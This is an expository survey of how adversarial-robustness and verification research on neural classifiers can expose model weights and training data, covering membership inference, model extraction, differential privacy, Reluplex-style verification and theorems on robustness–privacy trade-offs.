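# Privacy and Confidentiality Risks of Adversarial and Robustness Research on Neural Networks

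## What can leak from a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which a training procedure fits to example data. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how such programs fail when someone deliberately tries to make them fail. Researchers attack networks, train networks to withstand attack, and try to prove that a particular network withstands it. This work requires them to examine a network's weights or a large number of its answers, and both carry information that someone may want to keep secret. For example, the company that paid for the training may treat the weights as a trade secret, and people whose medical records are in the training set may not want anyone to know that.

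### Classifiers and adversarial examples

Most of this research concerns classifiers, programs that give each input one label from a fixed set. A classifier might label software as malicious or harmless, or a photograph by the road sign in it. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, describe most models as a function h of an input x and a list of weights θ. The developer collects a training set of n inputs xᵢ with their correct labels yᵢ, and chooses a loss function ℓ, which is large when the prediction is far from the correct label. Training is then a search for weights that make the average loss small:

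min_θ (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(h(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Developers usually search for a neural network's weights by gradient descent. They compute how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, move all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. After training, the weights stay fixed and the model predicts labels for new inputs.

Training lowers the loss on the records in the training set, so a trained network usually fits those records better than it fits new ones. Some of this gap may be unavoidable. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites a theoretical result by Vitaly Feldman that a learner has to memorise training labels to get close to the lowest achievable error.

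An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. In one well-known demonstration, researchers made a classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its answer changes from one label to another. The pointwise robustness at an input is the distance to the nearest input that the model labels differently, and an adversarial example exists wherever this distance is small.

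The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer trains on worst-case perturbed versions of the training examples. The training problem gains an inner maximum:

min_θ (1/n) Σᵢ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ r} ℓ(h(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ)

Here δ is the change to the input and r is the size of the largest change the developer wants the model to withstand. At each step, the developer looks for the δ that most increases the loss on each example, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed example with its correct label. The standard way to look for δ is projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves the result back to within r of the original whenever it goes further. Robustness papers usually call this radius ε, a symbol that privacy papers use for something unrelated.

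Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs, and it does not prove that the model is robust. Robustness verification proves that no input within a given distance of a chosen input changes the model's answer. A distance proven this way is called a certified radius.

What an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients directly. One with black-box access can only query the model and see its answers, like a customer of an online service. In the hard-label setting, those answers are labels without scores to show how close the model came to answering differently. Vassilev and colleagues report that even in this setting, recent attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to find an adversarial example.

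Authors define "white-box" differently. Vassilev and colleagues reserve it for an attacker who knows everything, including the training data. Such an attacker has no reason to ask whose records are in the data, so most privacy attacks could never be white-box under that definition. But they also call privacy attacks white-box when the attacker has only the architecture and weights. The narrower meaning, access to the weights, is the useful one for questions about leakage.

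### The model's secrets and the data's secrets

Researchers in this field took up privacy late. An influential taxonomy from 2006, by Marco Barreno and colleagues, sorted attacks into integrity violations, which let harmful inputs get past a filter, and availability violations, which make the filter useless by blocking legitimate traffic. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) added a third kind, in which the attacker obtains information from the learner that compromises the privacy of the system's users. They considered it different enough from the other two to discuss separately, and they covered privacy-preserving learning alongside the attacks on spam filters and network monitors that take up most of the paper.

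In that paper, Huang and colleagues also discuss the model's own workings as something an attacker might want on the way to another goal. They describe earlier work by Lowd and Meek on evading linear classifiers, the simplest kind, whose decision boundary is a flat surface. The attacker sends queries to estimate the parameters of that surface, then picks an input just on the far side of it. The Berkeley group then showed that an attacker can evade a broader family of classifiers, where one of the two labels covers a convex region, without reconstructing the whole boundary. The attacker searches directly for an input that evades detection and is close to the one they wanted to use, and the number of queries grows only polynomially.

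Papernot and colleagues define confidentiality with respect to the model or its training data. An attack on confidentiality may try to expose the model's structure and parameters, which can be valuable intellectual property, or the training data, such as the patient records used to train a diagnostic model.

Researchers have never used "privacy" and "confidentiality" consistently. Papernot's group uses "confidentiality" for secrets about both the model and its training data. Vassilev and colleagues note that the field has tended to say "privacy" for both, and Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi (2022), in *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing*, sometimes use the two words interchangeably. A "privacy attack" in the literature may therefore be a theft of weights that exposes nobody's personal data. It helps to say "model confidentiality" when the secret is the weights or architecture, and "training-data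 privacy" when it is a fact about the training records.

Membership inference, the mildest attack on training-data privacy, tries to determine whether a record the attacker already has was in the training set. If a hospital trains a model on patients with a rare disease, an insurer who has an applicant's test results and can tell that they were in the training set learns the diagnosis. Models usually fit their training records better than new ones, so in the simplest method the attacker computes the model's loss on the record and guesses "member" if the loss is below a threshold. More careful attackers train shadow models, which are imitations of the target whose training sets they know, to learn how a model's outputs differ between members and non-members.

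Model inversion uses a trained model to reconstruct inputs that resemble its training data. Suppose an office door uses a model that recognises employees' faces, with one label per employee. An attacker who searches for the image that the model most confidently labels with a given name may get something like that person's face. The result is a typical image for that label. According to Vassilev and colleagues, inversion produces images similar to those in the training set but does not directly recover the originals. The harm depends on what the label covers. A typical image for "dog" reveals very little, but if the label covers one person, the image shows roughly what that person looks like.

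Stronger reconstruction is possible in some settings. The same taxonomy cites Haim and colleagues, who recovered training examples of a binary classifier from its weights. Attribute inference falls between membership inference and full reconstruction, because the attacker already knows part of a record and infers the sensitive rest. In property inference, the attacker learns about the training set as a whole, such as the share of records from a particular demographic group.

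Model extraction attacks a model's confidentiality by using its answers to recover its weights or build a working copy. For example, a bank might sell access to a model that flags fraudulent card payments. A rival could buy a large number of answers, train its own network on them, and offer the same service without collecting the bank's data. Such a copy need not have the same weights as the original. An attacker cannot recover the weights exactly from answers, because swapping two neurons within a layer, along with their connections, rearranges the weights without changing any answer.

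The two kinds of secret are distinct, but losing one can endanger the other. Vassilev and colleagues note that model extraction is often a step towards further attacks, because an attacker who has the weights has moved from black-box to white-box access. Haim's reconstruction of training data needed white-box access. Leaked information about the training data threatens the weights less directly, since learning that one patient was in the training set reveals almost nothing about them.

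### Differential privacy, and what it protects

The attacks above are all particular methods, and a model that resists today's methods may fall to next year's. Differential privacy is a guarantee that holds against any method. It applies to a randomised computation M, which could be a survey statistic or a whole training run whose output is a list of weights. Two databases are neighbours if they differ in one row. In the form that Huang and colleagues give, M is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbours D₁ and D₂ and every possible output t,

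log( Pr[M(D₁) = t] / Pr[M(D₂) = t] ) ≤ ε

Changing one row can therefore multiply the probability of any output by at most e^ε. At ε = 0.1 that factor is about 1.1, so whoever sees the output can hardly tell which of the two databases produced it. A common relaxation lets the probability exceed this bound by a small amount δ, which is different from the δ in adversarial training.

The standard way to get the guarantee is to add noise in proportion to how much one row could change the result. For example, if 1,000 yes-or-no answers are scored 1 and 0, changing one person's answer moves the average by at most 0.001. Adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 0.001/ε achieves ε-differential privacy, and at ε = 0.1 the published average is typically off by about one percentage point. With more respondents, the same protection needs less noise.

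Huang and colleagues illustrate the strength of the guarantee with an attacker who knows every row except the last and has unlimited computing power. The attacker simulates M's responses for each possible value of the missing row and compares them with a sample of M's real responses. If ε is small enough, the sampling error exceeds the differences between the simulations, and the attack fails with high probability, even if the attacker chose all the other rows.

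The definition also limits membership inference. If an attacker wrongly identifies a fraction p of outsiders as members, the attacker can correctly identify at most a fraction e^ε·p of the real members. With ε = 1 and p = 1%, the limit is about 2.7%.

The protection that differential privacy gives a person depends on what counts as a row in the dataset. If each row is one photograph and one person contributed 50, the guarantee of ε applies to each photograph, but the bound for the person can grow to 50ε. At ε = 0.1, the factor of 1.1 becomes about 148. Some robustness methods apply the same inequality to the pixels of a single input instead of to training records, so that no small change to the picture can change the model's output much. This limits adversarial examples but doesn't protect the people in the training set.

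The most widely used method for protecting training records is DP-SGD. The developer computes a separate gradient for each record, shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit (clipping), adds random noise to the sum of the gradients, and then uses the result to update the weights. Clipping limits how much any single record can change the weights, and the noise hides the influence that remains.

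Differential privacy reduces accuracy, and practitioners often accept a large ε to limit the loss. The 2020 US census release used ε = 19.61, for which e^ε is about 330 million. A bound that loose guarantees very little, though the true leakage may be far smaller. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend auditing, in which the developer attacks the trained model and measures how much it leaks.

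Differential privacy for the training records does not protect the model itself. An attacker can still extract the weights of a network trained with DP-SGD. The privacy guarantee does not cover extraction because it already assumes that the attacker may see the weights.

Some cryptographic tools hide the inputs to a computation, but the result can still reveal private information. Secure two-party computation lets two parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs, and a zero-knowledge proof establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Huang and colleagues noted in 2011 that even when parties pool their training data cryptographically, the resulting classifier may leak the training records.

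### Three claims

NIST's current taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, separates attacks on robustness from attacks on secrecy. It classifies evasion, its term for attacks with adversarial examples, as an integrity violation, and model extraction, reconstruction, membership inference and property inference as privacy compromises. It discusses trade-offs between robustness and each of accuracy, fairness and explainability, and between privacy and fairness, but not between robustness and privacy. The latest final edition is from March 2025. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor that focuses on attacks on AI agents, with comments open until 18 December.

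To ask whether robustness research endangers privacy, readers have to combine parts that the taxonomy keeps separate. The answer comes in at least three versions, which people often confuse even though each needs different evidence.

1. **The research tools leak.** The methods that researchers use to attack, measure or verify a network need secret information, or disclose it in their results. Projected gradient descent needs gradients, and the verification methods of Guy Katz, Osbert Bastani, Xiaowei Huang and their colleagues work from the weights. This could be a serious problem for a company guarding its model even if the model had memorised nothing about anyone.

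2. **Robust models leak.** A network that has gone through adversarial training exposes more about its training records than an ordinary network would. There is an obvious way this might happen, since adversarial training pushes the loss down on a whole neighbourhood around each training record, which could widen the gap between members and non-members. To test it, one trains networks both ways on the same data and runs the same membership inference attacks on each.

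3. **Private models are less robust.** Training with DP-SGD makes a network easier to fool. If so, developers have to choose how much of each property they want, but a fragile private model has not leaked anything by being fragile. The comparison is also easy to get wrong, because DP-SGD lowers ordinary accuracy too, and a model that already misclassifies an input needs no adversary.

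## What robustness measurement and verification need and reveal

Examining the methods themselves is one way to test the claim that the research tools leak. Three papers from 2016 and 2017 strongly influenced how researchers measure and verify robustness, and the methods in all three require white-box access.

### Measuring distance within one linear region

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, started from a flaw in how researchers tested defences. A typical team generated adversarial examples with one attack, trained the network on them, and then tested it with the same attack. The network could pass by learning to resist that attack while staying just as open to others. Bastani and colleagues wanted a measure that didn't favour any one attack, so they formalised the pointwise robustness of a classifier f at an input x*:

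ρ(f, x*) = inf{ r ≥ 0 : some x with ‖x − x*‖∞ ≤ r has f(x) ≠ f(x*) }

The distance ‖·‖∞ is the largest change to any single coordinate, which for an image means the largest change to any pixel. From ρ they built two statistics for the network as a whole. Adversarial frequency is the probability that a random input has an adversarial example within r:

φ(f, r) = Pr[ρ(f, x*) ≤ r]

Adversarial severity is the average distance for those vulnerable inputs:

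μ(f, r) = E[ρ(f, x*) | ρ(f, x*) ≤ r]

A smaller μ is worse because it means smaller changes are enough. In the experiments, r was 20 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

Computing ρ exactly is usually intractable, so one method approximates it using a property of ReLU networks. A ReLU is a node that passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. As long as no ReLU switches between these two states, the network's scores are linear functions of the input. The method runs the network on x*, records the state of each ReLU, and writes a linear inequality that keeps it in that state. It adds inequalities that give the second-ranked label the highest score, then finds the closest point to x* that satisfies all of them. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The coefficients of the inequalities come from the network's weights, so writing the program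 requires having the weights.

The search covers one linear region and one alternative label, so it can miss a closer adversarial example elsewhere. The measured adversarial frequency may therefore be too low, but not too high. For LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, Bastani and colleagues still measured a frequency of 7.15%, compared with 1.32% using an earlier optimisation attack called L-BFGS. After two rounds of retraining on L-BFGS examples, the L-BFGS figure fell to 0.99%, but the linear program found adversarial examples for 6.97% of inputs. Two rounds of retraining on the linear program's examples reduced its figure to 5.03%.

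For each input, the measurement produces a distance and an adversarial example at that distance. It requires the network's weights and some test inputs. The retraining also requires the training set, because it needs an adversarial example for every training record.

### Turning the whole network into constraints

Searching one linear region can't prove that neighbouring regions are safe. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) removed that restriction by extending the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear constraints, to handle ReLUs in either state.

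Reluplex gives each ReLU node two variables, one for its value before the ReLU and one for its value after. Linear equations connect each "before" variable to the "after" variables of the previous layer, and their coefficients are the weights. In the small example that Katz and colleagues work through, an input v₁₁ feeds two hidden nodes with weights 1 and −1. The starting table of equations, called the tableau, includes

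a₁ = −v₁₁ + v₂₁ᵇ
a₂ = v₁₁ + v₂₂ᵇ

where the superscript b marks a "before" variable and the solver has to bring a₁ and a₂ to zero. Anyone who sees these equations can read off the two weights. The solver later rewrites the tableau by scaling and adding rows. This never changes the set of solutions, so a log of any intermediate tableau would give away the weights too, after some algebra.

The user then adds the negation of the property to check. To verify robustness at x within a distance δ, the user asks for an input within δ of x that gets a different label. The solver tries values for the variables and repairs those that break a constraint. If it has to repair the same ReLU too often, it splits the problem into two cases, one for each state of the ReLU. It returns either SAT with an input that violates the property, or UNSAT, meaning no such input exists. The implementation used floating-point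 arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues do not claim that an UNSAT answer is completely safe from rounding error.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU nodes, took five inputs such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and scored five possible manoeuvres. At one test point, the solver found adversarial examples for δ = 0.1, 0.075 and 0.05, and ruled them out for δ = 0.025 and 0.01. The pointwise robustness there is between 0.025 and 0.05, and they note that a binary search on δ can narrow such an interval as far as needed.

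### Searching layer by layer

Xiaowei Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) used exhaustive search instead in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. That paper doesn't discuss privacy. Xiaowei Huang, then at Oxford, is easily confused with Ling Huang of Intel Labs Berkeley, who also works on adversarial machine learning and was the first author of the 2011 paper that added privacy attacks to the taxonomy.

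Xiaowei Huang's group say they "work with the code of the network and its trained weights". Users of their tool, DLV, choose a region around an image and a family of small changes to the image, such as those a scratch or a different camera angle might cause. DLV replaces the region with a finite set of points and checks whether the label changes at any of them. If it finds no change, it moves one layer deeper, works out a corresponding region of hidden-node values, and searches that region in finer steps. If the label changes at a point in a hidden layer, DLV runs the layers backwards to get an image that produces those hidden-node values.

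In a toy example, the tool first checked nine points in and around a two-dimensional input and found no label change. It then searched the first hidden layer and found a label change. A customer with black-box access could have run the first search with nine queries. The second search sets the values of hidden nodes directly, which requires access to the network's internals.

DLV either reports that the network is safe for the chosen region and changes or returns an adversarial example. One such example was a stop sign that a network classified as a speed limit of 30. The guarantee requires steps small enough that the label cannot change undetected between neighbouring points, and Katz and colleagues criticise the method for depending on this. Relying on this condition allowed Xiaowei Huang and colleagues to run DLV on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though they had to limit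 the changes to a selected subset of the hidden values.

Verification still needs the network's weights. *Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. It stores the network's internal features for a chosen image and runs Reluplex on the final layers, then uses the earlier layers' weights to turn any counterexample back into a picture.

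### Where the privacy concern comes from

None of the three founding papers discusses privacy or model confidentiality, and their authors had little reason to. Bastani's and Xiaowei Huang's groups worked with standard public image datasets, and the 138-million-parameter network was a public download. Two of *Reluplex*'s five authors, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, had also co-written the paper that proposed using a network for ACAS Xu. Those networks stood in for a large computed table of manoeuvres, so there were no personal records for an attacker to find. Developers who verify their own networks on their own computers also disclose nothing.

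The access requirement becomes a problem when a manufacturer has to prove a network's safety to someone else. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiaowei Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes certification as a process in which a manufacturer shows an authority, such as the European Aviation Safety Agency, before deployment that a product behaves correctly. The manufacturer has to hand over the weights if the authority is to run Reluplex itself; otherwise the manufacturer runs it and the authority has to trust the reported result.

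Song, Luan and colleagues (2026), who build cryptographic alternatives to ordinary verifiers, write in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* that verification "demands full access to model parameters and input data". They list Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, among the tools that assume such access. They also point out that the input being checked can be confidential. If a hospital checks whether a diagnostic model is robust on a patient's scan, whoever runs an ordinary verifier sees the scan.

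In *Certified but Private*, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) write that exposing a model's weights can enable white-box attacks and leak information about the training data. In their example, a hospital can't show its model to an auditor because the weights may reveal protected health information.

These claims are not equally well supported. The equations of the three founding methods show directly that a verifier needs the weights. Patients are at risk only if the verifier attacks the weights and the model has retained something about individual patients. Zhong and colleagues cite this risk as a reason to hide the weights, but they report no case in which a verifier recovered anyone's record. Song and colleagues want to hide the weights because they are valuable intellectual property, and their privacy concern is the input data.

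### What one exact answer gives away

Suppose the developer keeps the weights and releases only results. A small example shows how much a single result can disclose. Take a linear classifier with two inputs and weights w = (3, 4) and b = −5, which gives a positive label when 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 > 0. At the input (3, 4) the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The ordinary straight-line distance to the decision boundary is the score divided by the length of w:

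20 / √(3² + 4²) = 20 / 5 = 4

The nearest boundary point is (0.6, 0.8).

Suppose someone who doesn't know w or b learns that point. The shortest path from an input to a straight line meets the line at a right angle. The path from (0.6, 0.8) to (3, 4) is (2.4, 3.2), which points in the same direction as (3, 4), so the boundary has the form 3x₁ + 4x₂ = c. It passes through (0.6, 0.8), so c = 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. The label at (3, 4) shows which side is positive, and this person can now predict the label of every input. They still don't know the scale of w and b, since w = (6, 8) and b = −10 would give the same labels.

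This works just as well with a million inputs, because the nearest boundary point then has a million coordinates and shows the boundary's direction in all of them.

What the recipient learns depends on how distance is measured. Bastani's and Katz's groups use the largest change to any coordinate. By that measure, the closest boundary point to (3, 4) is about (0.14, 1.14), reached by lowering both coordinates by 20/7. That direction shows only that both weights are positive. The recipient learns one point on the boundary but would need further answers to work out its slope.

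In a ReLU network, even the ordinary distance discloses only the nearby part of the boundary. Suppose the score is

3·max(0, x₁) + 4·max(0, x₂) − 5

When both inputs are positive, this network is the same as the linear classifier, and the boundary point nearest to (3, 4) is still (0.6, 0.8). When x₁ is negative, the first ReLU outputs zero and the boundary becomes the horizontal line x₂ = 1.25. Someone who extended the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5 across the whole plane would compute a score of −2 at (−3, 3) and wrongly predict a negative label, since the network's score there is 7.

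One exact answer gives one flat piece of the boundary, or less if the nearest point is a corner where pieces meet. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, though many may never occur. In a deeper network, the slope of each piece also depends on products of weights from several layers, so it does not reveal the individual weights. Recovering all the weights takes many exact answers and a way to fit the pieces together, which full weight-recovery attacks provide.

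### Verdicts, radii and counterexamples

Most verification results disclose less than an exact nearest point. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information. If a developer announces that the linear classifier above is robust at (3, 4) to a distance of 3, the recipient learns that the boundary stays outside a circle of radius 3 centered there, which is true of infinitely many lines.

The protection weakens if the recipient can choose the questions. Someone who knows that the distance is less than 8 can ask about 4, then about 2 or 6, and so on. Ten exact verdicts are enough to find the distance to within 0.01. Katz and colleagues suggest this binary search for measuring robustness, and it would work just as well for an attacker.

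One exact radius does not determine the direction of the boundary, because infinitely many lines touch a circle of radius 4. Two more radii do. The distance is 4.6 at the input (4, 4) and 4.8 at (3, 5), and both inputs have the same label as (3, 4). Moving one unit to the right adds 0.6 and moving one unit up adds 0.8, which gives the slope of the boundary. For a linear classifier with d input coordinates, d + 1 exact radii at suitably chosen inputs are enough to recover the classifier, or 785 radii for a digit image of 28 × 28 pixels. This also works when distance means the largest change to any coordinate.

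Real tools rarely give exact radii. A certified radius is a lower bound, so if it is 2.5, the boundary is at least that far away and may be much further. Bastani's linear program gives an upper bound, because it finds an actual adversarial example but may miss a closer one. Either bound reveals less about the boundary's position than the true distance would. A statistic for the whole network, such as the 7.15% figure for LeNet, is safer still because it gives almost no information about where the boundary lies near any particular image.

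A counterexample is a specific input on the other side of the boundary. If it is the nearest one, it can reveal the local direction, as in the worked example. The input that Reluplex returns with a SAT answer is not necessarily the nearest, and it shows only that the boundary passes somewhere between it and the original input. A recipient who can also query the model can find the crossing point by repeatedly halving the interval between the two inputs. Unlike a verdict or a radius, a counterexample can also be used directly to attack the model.

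Counterexamples can also expose data to people who don't have the model's weights. An adversarial image that differs from the original by at most 20 out of 255 at each pixel is a recognisable copy of it. Xu and colleagues start from training images, and they note that people can still recognise a handwritten 6 despite the added noise. This is harmless with public digits, but if the original were a patient's scan, publishing the counterexample would publish a slightly altered scan, and anyone who knew the procedure would also know that the scan came from the training set. This would happen even if the model had memorised nothing. A developer can avoid the leak by using inputs that are already public or by withholding the counterexamples.

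An authority that doesn't trust the developer may want a proof along with the verdict. An ordinary proof of robustness refers to the network's equations, so checking it requires the weights. Zhong and colleagues found that even stating which of a few cases applied to a node would disclose information about bounds computed from the private weights, so they redesigned their proof to avoid this.

Even Song and colleagues' secure two-party protocol gives the owner of the input a lower bound on the gap between two labels' scores. For the linear classifier, if each coordinate can change by at most 1, that bound would be 13 at (3, 4), 16 at (4, 4) and 17 at (3, 5). Subtracting the first bound from each of the other two gives 3 and 4, which are the classifier's weights, including their scale.

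## Theorems on whether robustness and privacy conflict

Several groups have proved theorems that bear on the other two claims, that robust models leak private information and that private models are easier to fool. The theorems seem at first to contradict each other, because differential privacy produces robustness in some and hinders it in others.

### When adversarial training widens the loss gap

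In 2019, Song, Shokri and Mittal reported experiments in which adversarially trained models revealed more about which examples were in their training data than ordinary models did. Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, proved that this doesn't have to happen, at least for one very simple kind of data.

In Hayes's model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each of the input's d coordinates comes from a normal distribution with mean yμ and standard deviation σ, so the centres of the two classes are 2μ apart in every coordinate. The classifier is linear, with weights θ between −c and c, and its loss is −y⟨θ, x⟩. Ordinary training sets each weight to c if the average of y·x in that coordinate over the n training records is positive, and to −c if it is negative.

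Hayes measures membership risk by the loss gap, which is the average loss on new inputs minus the average loss on training records. Under assumptions taken from earlier work by Sablayrolles and colleagues, the best membership attack compares a record's loss with a threshold, so a wider gap helps the attacker. If adversarial training allows each coordinate to change by up to r, the gaps for ordinary and adversarial training are

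G_ord = K · exp(−nμ²/2σ²)

G_adv = K · [ exp(−n(r−μ)²/2σ²) + exp(−n(r+μ)²/2σ²) − exp(−nμ²/2σ²) ]

where K = dcσ√(2/πn) in both. Hayes derives two cases:

- If r < μ and n > (σ²/2μr) · log((μ+r)/(μ−r)), adversarial training widens the gap.
- If r = 2μ, adversarial training narrows the gap for every n.

With μ = σ = 1 and r = 0.5, the condition on n becomes n > log 3 ≈ 1.1, so two training records are enough for adversarial training to leak more than ordinary training. With ten records, the formulas give a gap about 42 times as wide for adversarial training as for ordinary training.

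This happens because adversarial training moves the threshold at which a weight switches. Under ordinary training, a weight changes sign when its average crosses zero, which is unlikely because the average is usually near μ. Under adversarial training, the threshold is r. If r is close to μ, small chance differences in which records the developer collected determine many of the weights, and the weights then fit those records. At r = 2μ, the threshold is as far from μ as it was under ordinary training, so this effect disappears.

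The formula Hayes uses for adversarial training, taken from an earlier paper, is wrong when the size of an average is below r. The weight that minimises the worst-case loss is then zero, but the formula reverses the weight's sign instead. The correct gap is halfway between G_ord and Hayes's G_adv. The correction reduces the factor of 42 to about 21 but never changes which gap is wider.

The case r = 2μ has little practical meaning. A change that large moves an input from the centre of one class to the centre of the other, and Hayes concedes that the result should not be called an "adversarial example". With a large training set, nearly every average falls below r, so the corrected rule sets nearly every weight to zero and the classifier no longer separates the classes. Hayes reports that test error in the Gaussian model fell to zero even for very large perturbations, which is hard to reconcile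 with either version of the formula once the training set is large.

In a more useful case, when n is below σ²/μ², the same formulas imply that adversarial training narrows the gap for any r. With μ = 0.1 and σ = 1, this means training sets of fewer than 100 records. At n = 50 and r = 0.1, half the distance between the class centres, the corrected gap is 12% narrower than the ordinary one. Hayes points to a similar pattern with small sets of real images.

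The loss gap is an average, so a few unusual records can be easy to identify even when the gap is narrow. Hayes also assumes that one threshold suits all records and that no single record has much influence on the weights.

### Differential privacy over pixels

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) used the differential privacy inequality to make predictions robust. Their method, PixelDP, treats a single picture as the database and its pixels as the rows.

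The inequality requires a randomised computation, so PixelDP adds noise after one of the network's early layers. The amount of noise is proportional to the size of the largest attack the developer wants the network to withstand and to how much the layers before the noise can magnify a change in the picture. The later layers use only the noisy values, so the guarantee also holds for the scores.

Let A_k(x) be the noisy score for label k, a number between 0 and 1. For any two pictures x and x′ that differ by no more than the chosen attack size, and for every threshold t,

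Pr[A_k(x) > t] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A_k(x′) > t] + δ

The average of such a score equals the area under the curve Pr[A_k(x) > t] between t = 0 and t = 1. Integrating both sides over t therefore gives the same inequality for averages:

E[A_k(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[A_k(x′)] + δ

An attacker who replaces x with x′ wants to lower the top label's score and raise another's. The inequality limits both. Rearranging it shows that the top label's average score on x′ is at least (E[A_top(x)] − δ)/e^ε. Swapping x and x′ shows that any other label's average score on x′ is at most e^ε · E[A_other(x)] + δ. If the floor for the top label is above the ceiling for every other label, no attack of the chosen size can change the prediction. Multiplying out gives the test

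E[A_top(x)] > e^{2ε} · E[A_other(x)] + (1 + e^ε) · δ

Suppose the top label averages 0.7, the runner-up averages 0.3, ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.01. The top label's floor is 0.69/1.350 = 0.511 and the runner-up's ceiling is 1.350 × 0.3 + 0.01 = 0.415, so the predicted label cannot change. In the combined test, the right-hand side is 1.822 × 0.3 + 2.350 × 0.01 = 0.570, which is below 0.7. With scores of 0.6 and 0.4, the right-hand side would be 0.752, which exceeds 0.6, so PixelDP could not certify the prediction.

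In practice PixelDP estimates the averages by running the network repeatedly with fresh noise. Lecuyer and colleagues typically needed 300 runs to certify a prediction, which took 42 times as long as a single run. Because the averages are estimated, there is a small chance that a certificate is wrong.

The PixelDP guarantee does not protect training records. Its inequality compares the outputs of one trained network on two different pictures, whereas a guarantee for training records would compare networks trained on two datasets that differ in one record. A developer could hide a complete copy of the training set in an unused part of a PixelDP network's weights, and every certificate would still be valid. Lecuyer and colleagues state that their training algorithm "does not ensure DP of training data", and that differentially private training does not necessarily produce a PixelDP model.

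PixelDP does not keep the input image private either. It averages scores over hundreds of runs, which removes most of the noise that was hiding the pixels, and Lecuyer and colleagues note that the averaged scores are not differentially private.

### Hiding an input behind a stable label

A robust prediction can hide some information about the input. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a health service that recommends insulin to a user while someone else sees the recommendation. If the model would make the same recommendation for every record within a distance R of the user's, the recommendation does not reveal which of those records is the user's.

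They say that an input x has (R, α)-Robust Privacy if, with probability at least 1 − α, every input within R of x gets the same label. R is a certified radius, and α is the chance that the certificate is wrong. To prove what this hides, they imagine an observer who picks any x′ within R of x. A coin toss decides whether x or x′ goes into the model, and the observer sees the label and guesses which it was. If the two labels are the same, the observer is right half the time. In the remaining cases, which have probability at most α, the observer might always be right. The chance of a correct guess is therefore at most

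(1 − α)/2 + α = 1/2 + α/2

With α = 0.01, this is 50.5%. An exact verifier gives α = 0, so a network that passes ordinary verification at x has this property there without any extra mechanism.

A second theorem covers an observer who knows everything about the user except one number, such as age. The certificate guarantees that an observer who sees the label cannot rule out any value in a range at least 2R wide around the true one, provided that all the values in that range are possible. Jin and colleagues tested this on 100,000 health insurance records with a classifier that flags high-risk patients. The median range of ages compatible with a "high-risk" label grew modestly, from 23.5 to 29.96 years, while accuracy fell sharply, from 100% to 84.2%.

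The guarantee covers only the label. A service that also published the certified radius would disclose how far the input is from the decision boundary, and Robust Privacy does not limit that disclosure. Inputs close to the boundary have a small R and get little protection.

Like PixelDP, Robust Privacy compares two inputs to one network, so it doesn't limit what the network retains about its training records. Jin and colleagues still found that it hampers model inversion. A label-only attack on a face classifier succeeded 73% of the time without protection and 17% of the time with Robust Privacy, at 95.0% accuracy. A DP-SGD model with the same attack success was only 61.7% accurate. This reduction was measured for one attack and is not guaranteed. The DP-SGD models had no meaningful formal guarantee either, because their ε was above three million. Robust Privacy is not designed to stop model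 extraction, and Jin and colleagues found that an attacker could still train a copy of the network from its answers.

### Training noise and adversarial loss

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, analysed how DP-SGD affects robustness in a small convolutional network.

Each input in their model has two patches, one with a feature that indicates the label and one with random noise. The network has one trainable layer, with m ReLU nodes for each label, and a fixed output layer. The developer runs T steps of DP-SGD with clipping limit C and noise of standard deviation σₙ. Xu and Chen prove that, with high probability, the average loss under attack is at most

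L̄ + O( [ TC/m + √(Td)·σₙ/m + √d·σ₀ ] · r · d^{1−1/p} )

Here L̄ is the upper bound on the ordinary loss, d is the number of coordinates in a patch, σ₀ is the spread of the initial weights, r is the size of the attack, and p specifies the distance measure. If r limits the largest change to any coordinate, the last factor is d. The O(·) omits constant factors.

The σₙ term comes from the privacy noise, an independent random vector that each training step adds to every node's weights. Independent vectors partly cancel, so after T steps their sum has a length proportional to √(Td)·σₙ. The effect of an attack depends on the product of the weights and the change to the input, so a longer weight vector makes the same change more effective.

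If σₙ stays fixed, quadrupling the number of steps doubles this term. But keeping the same privacy guarantee over more steps requires more noise at each step. Xu and Chen note that the variance of the noise must grow in proportion to T, so this term and the clipping term, TC/m, both grow in proportion to T.

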